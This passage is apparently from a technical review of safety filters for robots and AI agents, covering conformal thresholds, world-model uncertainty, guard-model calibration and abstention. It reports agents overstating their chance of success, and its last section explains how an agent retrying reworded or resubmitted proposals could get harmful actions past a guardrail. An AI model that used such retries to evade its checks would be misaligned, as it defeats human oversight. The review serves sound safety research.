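A conformal threshold ε then separates familiar steps from unfamiliar ones. For a block-pulling task, Seo and colleagues held out 100 runs from the world model's data. They took the 95th percentile of each run's disagreement scores and set ε to the 96th smallest of these 100 values. A new run from the same source has at least a 95% chance of having no more than 5% of its steps score above ε.

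UNISafe treats every step with a disagreement *u* above ε as a failure by replacing the margin with min{ℓ(*z*), κ(ε − *u*)}, where κ is a positive constant. The value function is trained with this margin, so the filter also avoids familiar states from which every path leads to unfamiliar ones, and the fallback policy learns to return to familiar states. An extra rule stops the robot and calls for a person if even the fallback action has a disagreement above ε. In a test with a real robot arm, changing the colour of one block did not trigger this rule, but larger changes to the scene did.

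The conformal guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but does not limit how often the filter misses novel actions. An ensemble whose members always agreed would satisfy the guarantee without ever flagging anything. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold ε by 0.3 in the car test without failure data, the filter classed 56% of unsafe states as safe, up from 5%. The guarantee still held, because a higher threshold can only reduce false alarms. Setting the threshold on unfamiliar data would require examples of unfamiliar steps, which developers by definition do not have.

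Treating novelty as danger can also block harmless actions. In one of the car experiments, the space outside the map was safe but absent from the data, so the researchers used the car's true position to switch off the novelty penalty there. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would not be told in advance which new situations are harmless.

### Pulling blocks from a stack

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 successful and failed runs, then tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions. The cruder uncertainty measure in the last row also uses an ensemble but does not separate disagreement from expected noise.

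| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Steps on which the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe failed half as often as the unfiltered robot. Its failure rate was ten percentage points lower than the plain filter's, but its success rate was only four points higher because the share of unfinished runs rose by seven points. The two-point difference in failures between UNISafe and its cruder version could be due to chance in 1,000 runs. The difference in unfinished runs is far too large to be chance, so the better uncertainty measure mainly reduced false alarms.

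A plain filter can even increase failures. With a different control policy, trained to copy 200 safe runs, the robot failed 44% of the time without a filter, 51% with the plain filter and 15% with UNISafe. UNISafe left 28% of the tasks unfinished. The plain filter overestimates the safety of unfamiliar actions, so its fallback policy can propose dangerous ones. When the researchers also varied the blocks' size, weight and friction, UNISafe's failure rate rose to 22% with the original policy and 31% with the copying policy.

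The results were better in a test with a real robot arm and a Jenga tower. The training data had 720 runs, only 90 of them failures. The researchers then replayed the commands from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, while a filter checked each command. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the plain filter and in 8% with UNISafe, even though the plain filter had a stricter value limit to compensate for its optimism. With only 50 replays, UNISafe's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Because all the replayed runs had originally failed, the test did not measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a successful run.

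### Setting the threshold on known hazards

A conformal threshold can limit misses if developers calibrate it on dangerous actions instead of familiar ones. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) did this for a simulated ball that a planner steers through a maze. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or a movable block during the action or while braking afterwards. They collected one hazard from each of 598 runs, ranked the hazards by a classifier's danger score, and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. A new hazard from the same source then has at most a 2% chance of being missed.

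The filter met this limit overall, letting through 1.8% of hazards, but it let through 15% of the hazards that only the block caused. The block was visible in the camera images but missing from the world model's latent state. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair.

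A second image network, trained only to predict hazards, largely solved this. The filter then let through 2.9% of the block hazards and refused 16% of safe actions, down from 30%. But developers can train such a network only for hazards they have already labelled. Adding the same labels to the world model's own training helped much less.

Stricter limits on misses make the filter refuse more safe actions. With the original latent state, Mootz and colleagues found that lowering the permitted miss rate from 20% to 0.2% raised the share of safe actions refused from 4% to 67%. A limit of 1 in a million would require roughly one million calibration examples, all of them hazards. The probability that an allowed action causes harm differs from the miss rate because it also depends on how common hazards are. In this maze, 17% of the recorded actions were hazards, so with a permitted miss rate of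 2%, roughly 1 in 200 allowed actions would have caused a collision.

The guarantee covers random actions like those in the recorded data, but not actions chosen by a planner, which may favour the ones that the filter wrongly allows. When the researchers ran the planner, both filters still reduced collisions. Without a filter, 48% of runs ended in a collision, compared with 4% for the filter that couldn't detect the block and 7% for the one with the second network. But the planner reached only 39% of reachable goals with the filter that couldn't detect the block, compared with 72% with the other filter or none.

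### A slippery patch

UNISafe relies on the ensemble to disagree when the world model is wrong. Cao and Bansal (September 2026) tested this in *When World Models Lie*, using a simulated car and a slippery patch that made the car move 1.5 times as fast. They had trained the world model on 1,500 runs without the patch. When the car entered the patch, the ensemble's disagreement hardly changed, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Maps of the disagreement showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the patch.

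The ensemble calculates disagreement from the current state and the proposed action. As with the office assistant's temporary folder, the car's response to a familiar action had changed. All the ensemble's members had learned how the car normally moves, so they agreed on a wrong prediction.

Cao and Bansal's own filter uses the world model's past prediction errors. After each step, it measures the distance between the latent state the world model predicted and the one computed from the new camera image. Adaptive conformal inference turns the recent errors into a radius. The filter then searches the states within that radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest value it finds. Larger errors widen the radius, up to a maximum set from earlier runs, and make the filter more cautious. On the slippery patch, the error rose sharply at once, and the filter steered the car away in time.

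Checking the value function against itself did not work. ACoFi, another adaptive filter in the comparison, measures how far the value function is from the target used to train it. The value function and the target both came from the same wrong world model, so they remained consistent. ACoFi's error score was zero for several steps after the car entered the patch.

The comparison with UNISafe was less one-sided when a simulated robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the world model's natural errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures. They then created larger errors by changing the model's time step or feeding it old camera images. With these larger errors, UNISafe failed least often, but their filter completed the most tasks because UNISafe classed so many states as unfamiliar that the robot frequently stalled.

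They also made 480 runs with a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Each of four filters checked replays of 20 failed and 20 successful runs in each of three conditions. In familiar conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many, while the other two prevented few. UNISafe did well here because the jerk was an unusual action. When the filters received images ten frames (about two thirds of a second) old, the new filter again prevented many failures, and the best of the others prevented half as many. The old images looked normal, so they gave little cause for disagreement within the ensemble. These runs could not reveal UNISafe's tendency to stall, because the replayed commands did not depend on what the robot had done.

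On the slippery patch, the new filter had time to react because the car took several steps to go from the edge of the patch to the obstacle. The filter could not prevent an accident that happened at the same moment as the first error. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

What they do prove concerns prediction errors, and it is weak for short runs. With the settings from the simulated arm, there is at least a 95% chance that the share of steps with an error larger than the radius is at most

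0.2 + 0.1 + 17/*T*,

where *T* is the number of steps. For a run of 100 steps, this allows the true state to be outside the searched region 47% of the time. The proof also assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts making corrections that those runs did not contain.

### Why disagreement can shrink while errors grow

The slippery patch made single predictions wrong. Disagreement can also fail when a world model predicts many steps ahead, according to *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026). For each of four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged walker run, the researchers trained five world models of the type UNISafe uses. Each model had an ensemble of five networks to measure disagreement. Starting from the most familiar and the least familiar states, the models predicted 50 steps ahead without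 receiving new images. To measure the true error, the researchers carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the simulated ones.

Disagreement stayed low throughout when the models started from familiar states. From unfamiliar states, it was high at first but soon fell to the same level. The error in the predicted positions nevertheless kept growing in both cases. When the models received a new image at every step, their predictions from familiar states remained accurate.

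To explain this, Berger and colleagues propose that the predicted states drift toward regions where the model had a lot of training data, and the networks agree there regardless of what is happening to the real robot. By contrast, models that work directly with physical positions and speeds tend to make unstable predictions from unfamiliar states, which keeps disagreement high. The evidence for the drift comes mainly from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, and the researchers describe it as an observation rather than a definitive finding. The gap between disagreement and error is better established, because they measured it over 500 predicted runs for each type of model and starting state.

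The drift also made the models consistently overestimate the rewards of the actions, probably because a well-trained agent's data consist mostly of successful behaviour. Berger and colleagues did not test safety filters, but a filter's value function learns from the same kind of predictions, which extend up to 30 steps in UNISafe's robot tasks. If the predictions drift back to ordinary states, a sequence that really ends in a fall can appear to end well, as with the car that jumped out of the forbidden area.

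UNISafe is partly protected against this because its value is the minimum over the whole predicted future. A single step with high disagreement therefore marks a sequence as dangerous, even if every later step looks familiar. This catches sudden moves into unfamiliar situations, since disagreement was high at the start of such sequences, but it misses errors that build up over many steps without any one step exceeding the threshold.

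### Preparing for the worst plausible outcome

A filter can also prepare for bad outcomes before any error appears. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, train the value function against an adversary that changes the world model's predictions for the worse. The adversary can produce only outcomes that are close enough to the original prediction and look like real states. Conformal calibration on held-out runs sets both limits. This resembles the Bayesian guardrail's use of the most pessimistic plausible theory, but it searches over possible next states instead of theories.

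In one simulated task, a robot arm tilted one block so that another would slide off it onto a third, without knowing the sliding block's weight or friction. The robot failed in 54% of runs without a filter and in 19% with the new filter. A filter that drew ten random predictions and used the worst failed in 50%, because ten draws seldom include the rare bad outcome. When the new filter no longer required outcomes to look like real states, it predicted such bad outcomes that the robot never completed the task. With a real arm that slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, the new filter reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

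In a further test, Seo and Bajcsy replayed each of 100 successful runs under 20 settings of weight and friction. The filter reduced failures from 47% to 11%, but the robot completed the task in only 34% of the replays, about the same as without a filter. The method also assumes that the real outcome lies within the calibrated range. A slippery patch unlike anything in the training data could easily produce an outcome outside it.

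### From one failure in five to one in a million

These filters prevent many accidents, but their failure rates of 8% to 30% per task are far above 1 in a million. The rate per action is lower. UNISafe's runs in the block test lasted 96 steps on average, so a 20% failure rate corresponds to about 1 failure in 430 steps if the risk is spread evenly. That is still about 2,300 times a limit of 1 in a million, and UNISafe only halved the unfiltered failure rate of 41%. The tests were deliberately difficult, and a robot with a better control policy would propose fewer dangerous actions. But the tests cannot show whether the filter would also halve a rate of 1 in 100,000, because the rare failures that remain may be the ones that both the policy and the filter overlook.

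By the rule of three, confirming a failure rate of 1 in a million per step would take about 31,000 failure-free runs of that length. A simulator could produce that many, but only for the conditions it reproduces.

Some engineers therefore do not rely on the learned parts for any guarantee. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) use a world model only to rank actions. Fixed rules based on the robot's geometry, joint limits and braking distance decide which actions it may take. If no action passes, the robot stops, backs up, looks for other actions or calls a person. In simulation, the system failed to predict 21% of collisions with the rules alone and 14% when the learned ranking was added. The rules apply even when the world model is wrong, but they protect only against hazards that the engineers described in advance. Zhong and colleagues exclude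 unexpected loads, sensor blind spots and soft obstacles from any guarantee.

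## Agents that rate their own risk and abstain when unsure

Nobody can list every way an AI office assistant might damage a company's files, the way engineers can list a robot's joint limits and braking distance. Some developers therefore ask a language model to estimate how likely an action is to go wrong. Language models can forecast ordinary events fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models news summaries and 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. OpenAI's o3 had the best (lowest) Brier score of the models, 0.135, but expert forecasters did better. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Models have more trouble forecasting the results of their own work.

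### Agents overestimate their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs that change 107 lines across four files on average. One copy of a model wrote each repair. Another copy, which could read the files but not the test results, estimated the chance that the repair would work. It gave estimates before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished repair. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the finished repair before giving an estimate.

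| Model | Tasks completed | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average in the table is far above the true success rate. The estimates fell as the agents worked. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate. But the estimates fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drop barely helped predict failure.

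Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped in some cases. One failed repair added a field to a list, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another function would still omit the field from the result, and gave it 25%. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates by about 11 points on good repairs and 12 on bad ones. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates worked much better, with a calibration error of 1 percentage point instead of 30. For the other two models, estimates fell more on bad repairs than on good ones, but with only 100 tasks this could be chance.

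The estimates also ranked the tasks poorly. AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Estimates made after the work was done scored between 0.51 and 0.58, while those made beforehand scored between 0.53 and 0.64, despite using less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair can raise the model's estimate, although the differences could be due to chance.

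Combining the three models' predictions would not have solved the problem because, as with ensembles of image classifiers, their agreement was not evidence of accuracy. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

The study doesn't measure harm probabilities directly, because a repair can fail harmlessly, or work and still delete something important. But it does show that models can be badly wrong about outcomes that occur in most runs, which are much easier to learn about than outcomes that occur once in a million runs.

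### Confidence over a whole run

One remedy is to ignore the agent's stated confidence and estimate its chance of success from how it behaved. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculated 48 features from the probabilities that a model gave to its own words during a run, such as how much they varied within a step and how they changed between steps, and trained a logistic regression to predict success from them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the calibration error was 66 percentage points for the agent's stated confidence and 3 for the new method. The AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate successes from failures, rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. The method had therefore mostly learned how often the agent fails on such questions, and was only slightly better at predicting which ones it would fail.

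This knowledge did not always carry over to new tasks. When Zhang and colleagues trained the method on multiple-choice questions and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, the error was 50 points, even though the features of the two sets looked similar. Training on seven benchmarks together worked better. The error on an eighth, GAIA, which tests planning and tool use, was 12 points, slightly lower than for a version trained on GAIA itself. The labels came from a language-model judge that agreed with human experts 90 to 95% of the time. Such labels are too inaccurate to check a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, because the judge's mistakes would far outnumber the failures.

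In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) had agents state at each step the probability that they would succeed in the end. The agents had at most six steps to answer questions by searching for articles, or at most 50 to do chores in a simulated household. The table shows the stated probability minus the true success rate, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Early steps | Late steps |
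|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | +30 | +83 |

In all four cases the agents became more overconfident as the run went on, although the late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 estimates. Most long runs are going badly, and the agents did not lower their stated probabilities enough to reflect this. In the household, a forecast based only on the number of steps taken had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen's runs, compared with 0.53 for Qwen's own estimates.

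Low stated confidence in the next action might have stopped the agent in time, but the agent rarely reported it before its first mistake. Lin and colleagues found the first wrong step in each run using the simulator's planner, which can calculate how far the agent is from its goal. Qwen's average confidence in that step was 86%, but only 10% of the runs with such an error succeeded.

### Guard models

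Many developers use a separate classifier, called a guard model, instead of asking the agent to rate its own risk. A guard model is usually a language model trained to label a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. Comparing the scores it gives the two labels yields a probability that the text is unsafe.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. Every model had an average calibration error above 10 percentage points, and several models made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. The errors depended heavily on the source of the text. Llama-Guard's calibration error was 10.5 points on answers from one language model and 49.4 on answers from another. On requests disguised to get past safeguards, WildGuard was good at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, but its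 calibration error was 34.9 points.

Newer training methods have reduced these errors. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a study of robustness training, reports 35 to 40% lower calibration errors for Llama Guard models. *UniGuard* (2026) penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence when a request appears in an unfamiliar format, because a person can review the uncertain cases. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that estimates how well the text fits each of the labels "safe" and "unsafe", then compares the two estimates. Its average calibration error was 8.8 points, against 13.8 for Qwen3Guard, a leading conventional guard, but Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones.

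*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports the lowest calibration error in these studies. Its system, ResponseGuard, takes a request and an answer, with or without an image, and gives a harm probability without writing out any reasoning. Its calibration error was 4.3 points, which a simple correction reduced to 1.5.

None of this evidence covers harm probabilities below 1%. If the calibration error is computed with ten confidence groups of equal width, an answer with a 9% chance of being unsafe and one with a 1 in a million chance fall in the same group, because the guard is more than 90% confident that each is safe. A guard could confuse the two with little effect on the calibration error.

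Some guards cannot express very small probabilities usefully. Na designed ResponseGuard so that its log-odds always lie between −10 and 10. Its lowest possible harm probability before correction is about 1 in 22,000, so a guardrail that vetoes anything above 1 in a million would block every answer. A rival guard that reasons before giving its verdict has scores that are too extreme, with 99.8% at zero or one. When Na allowed this guard to flag only 1% of harmless answers, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones.

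### Abstaining on the riskiest cases

An operator who cannot trust the numbers may still be able to use their order. In abstention, also called selective prediction, the system handles the cases it rates as least risky and hands the others to a fallback, such as a person. If *s*(*x*) is the risk score for a case *x* and *t* is the cutoff, then

coverage = P(*s*(*X*) ≤ *t*)

selective risk = P(error | *s*(*X*) ≤ *t*).

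Coverage is the share of cases the system handles itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Moving the confidence cutoff traces out the risk-coverage curve. ResponseGuard's error rate was 17.2% when it handled every case and 5.5% when it handled only the half it was most confident about. The half it declined contained 84% of its errors.

This curve depends only on how the predictor ranks actions by risk, so abstention can work even when the probabilities are poorly calibrated. Suppose a predictor's harm probabilities are all 1,000 times too low. A guardrail that compares them with a fixed veto threshold will let dangerous actions through, but one that refers the riskiest 10% of actions to a person will refer the same actions as if the probabilities were right.

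Good calibration doesn't guarantee that abstention will work. Llama's estimates of success in the household task had an AUROC of 0.29, so its successful runs usually got lower estimates than its failed ones. Lin and colleagues applied a correction that could not reverse the order of the estimates, so it could only flatten them to about 11%, the share of estimates that came from successful runs. The calibration error fell to zero, but an operator could no longer use the estimates to decide which runs to stop.

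The ranking matters most for novel actions. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful in familiar ways, and the predictor ranks most of those 100 as risky. In the last column, ten of the harmless actions that the predictor rated safest are replaced by novel harmful ones with equally low scores.

| Coverage | Familiar harms let through | Selective risk | Selective risk with ten novel harms |
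|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1.00% | 1.10% |
| 90% | 20 | 0.22% | 0.33% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.04% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 0 | 0% | 1.00% |

Reducing the coverage from 50% to 10% makes the remaining actions four times as dangerous on average, because the guardrail refers thousands of harmless actions but keeps all ten novel harms. Without the novel harms, reducing the coverage would always make the remaining actions safer, and an operator who had drawn the curve from familiar actions would expect no harm at 10% coverage.

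Even on familiar work, abstaining does little to lower an agent's failure rate if its estimates only weakly separate successes from failures. The estimates Claude made before its programming tasks had an AUROC of 0.64. If the estimates for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, dropping the half of the tasks that Claude rated least likely to succeed lowers the failure rate only from 73% to about 65%.

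The operator also can't tell from the ranking where to put the cutoff. The classic rule compares the probability of an error with the loss from abstaining, so it needs accurate probabilities, as the loss-based veto threshold does. Without them, the operator has to measure the selective risk on real outcomes, which again takes about 3 million harmless actions to support a limit of 1 in a million.

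### A robot that asks which bowl

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, turned abstention into a working procedure called KnowNo. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A robot that guesses wrong could start a fire. KnowNo decides whether to ask in four steps:

1. A language model writes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
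2. The model gives each option a probability, as if answering a multiple-choice question.
3. The program removes every option below a cutoff.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

If the cutoff is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both are above the cutoff, so the robot asks for help. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.9, the robot goes ahead.

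The cutoff comes from conformal prediction. Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios with known correct answers and recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct option in each. To be 99% confident of a success rate of at least 85%, they set the cutoff at the 44th lowest of these probabilities. The correct option meets this cutoff in about 89% of the 400 scenarios, which leaves a margin in case those scenarios were unusually easy. For tasks with several steps, the program uses the lowest probability that the correct option gets at any step, so the target success rate applies to the whole task.

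In simulated and real tasks, including some with ambiguous positions, numbers or personal preferences, KnowNo reached its target success rates and needed 10 to 24% less help than the methods it was compared with. As with other conformal methods, the guarantee holds even if the model is poorly calibrated, but the robot then asks for help more often.

KnowNo's guarantee is much too weak for rare disasters. With 400 calibration scenarios, the lowest failure rate it can guarantee with 99% confidence is about 1.1%. For a stricter limit, it has to keep every option and ask for help every time. A limit of 1 in a million would take about 4.6 million scenarios.

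A failure is dangerous when only one option remains and it is wrong, because the robot then acts without asking. If several options remain and none is correct, the person stops the robot. The guarantee limits how often dangerous failures happen in scenarios like the 400, but not in different ones. If a new kind of bowl looked like plastic but contained metal, the model might give "put the bowl in the microwave" a probability of 0.99, and the robot would do it without asking.

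### Do models abstain when they should?

KnowNo forces the robot to ask whenever several options remain. Most systems leave the decision to the language model, and recent benchmarks suggest that the model usually goes ahead. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out, based on 1,250 photographs from robotics datasets. Some instructions refer to an object that isn't there, while others are ambiguous or impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of them. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which is made for planning robot actions, abstained on 16.5%.

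Better prompts raised the abstention rate to 93.6% for the robotics model and 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The models could therefore recognise most of these problems but did not abstain by default. But all 6,069 instructions call for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. An operator would also need to know how often the same prompts make the robot refuse reasonable instructions.

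Language models showed a similar tendency in text-only tests. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, and worse even in mathematics and science, the focus of that training. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem can be solved, but that the models often fail to abstain when it can't. Using that internal signal better may help such models more than estimating uncertainty better.

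Models are better at abstaining when the reason to abstain is easy to see. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a benchmark of questions about a robot's surroundings, models abstained more reliably when the necessary visual evidence was absent. Novel dangers often provide no such cue, as in the example of the office assistant's temporary folder. Agents in the benchmark that could move around to look for an answer sometimes gave up too early and sometimes searched far too long.

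### The fallback has its own risk

Abstention moves a decision elsewhere, so the total risk includes whatever happens next:

total risk = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × fallback risk.

Suppose a guardrail handles 99% of actions itself with a harm rate of 1 in a million. It sends the remaining 1% to a person, whose decisions lead to harm once in 1,000 cases. The total risk is about 11 in a million, and 91% of it comes from the person's decisions, so improving the guardrail's selective risk would barely reduce the total.

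KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. The theory of learning to defer drops this assumption. Lin and colleagues explain that a system should hand over a case only if its own expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. High uncertainty is therefore not a sufficient reason to ask, because the person may know even less.

The system's best response also depends on what information it lacks. The user can usually clear up an ambiguous request. But if the office assistant asks an employee whether any program keeps its only records in the temporary folder, the employee may not know and may just say no. The assistant would do better to check which programs write to the folder.

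People also have limited time to review referred actions. Referring 1% of a million actions creates 10,000 questions, which take 167 hours to answer at one minute each. ResponseGuard had to refer half of all cases to reach an error rate of 5.5%. If reviewers begin to approve requests without reading them properly, the fallback risk in the formula rises, and a more cautious guardrail could make the whole system less safe.

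Stopping can itself cause harm, as it can for a car at motorway speed. If a software assistant has deleted an old customer database but not finished writing the new one, abstaining leaves the company with neither. Lin and colleagues note that two runs can have the same risk of failure even though asking a question could still rescue only one of them. A guardrail should therefore abstain before the first step that nobody can undo, even if the uncertainty would be lower a few steps later.

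### Trying again after a refusal

Some guardrails let a blocked agent propose something else, as OSGuard does. This is useful when the refusal was a false alarm, but every new proposal is also another chance for a miss. If the guardrail misses each variant of a harmful action with probability *m*, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* variants passes is

1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ.

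If a guardrail has a 2% miss rate and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 variants gets through is 64%. Keeping that chance at 2% would require a miss rate of about 0.04% per variant. If the guardrail instead recognises either all the variants or none of them, the chance stays at 2%. If each variant gets through in different circumstances, it can be as high as 100%.

Reworded proposals that pass are also much more likely to be harmful than proposals that pass at the first attempt. Suppose one task in 1,000 leads an agent to propose a harmful action, and the agent may try up to 50 variants. The guardrail independently misses 2% of harmful proposals and blocks 5% of harmless ones. About 1 in 47,000 actions that pass at the first attempt is harmful, compared with about 1 in 80 that pass only after a refusal. A predictor that scores each proposal separately doesn't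 take earlier refusals into account, so it gives both groups the same score despite an almost 600-fold difference in risk.

In this example, a small limit on attempts would block few harmless tasks. With three attempts instead of 50, a harmful action has a 6% chance of passing, and a harmless task would fail all three attempts only once in 8,000 times, provided the false alarms are independent. After the third refusal, the guardrail can send the task to a person along with the earlier proposals.

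The limit should also cover identical proposals. The reasoning guard in Na's tests samples its reasoning randomly, and two runs on the same case gave different verdicts 2.5% of the time for text and 7.8% for images. An agent could therefore get some actions approved by submitting them again. Storing the first verdict prevents this for exact copies, but to catch reworded proposals, the guardrail has to recognise that they would have the same effect as the original, which is hardest when the action is new.
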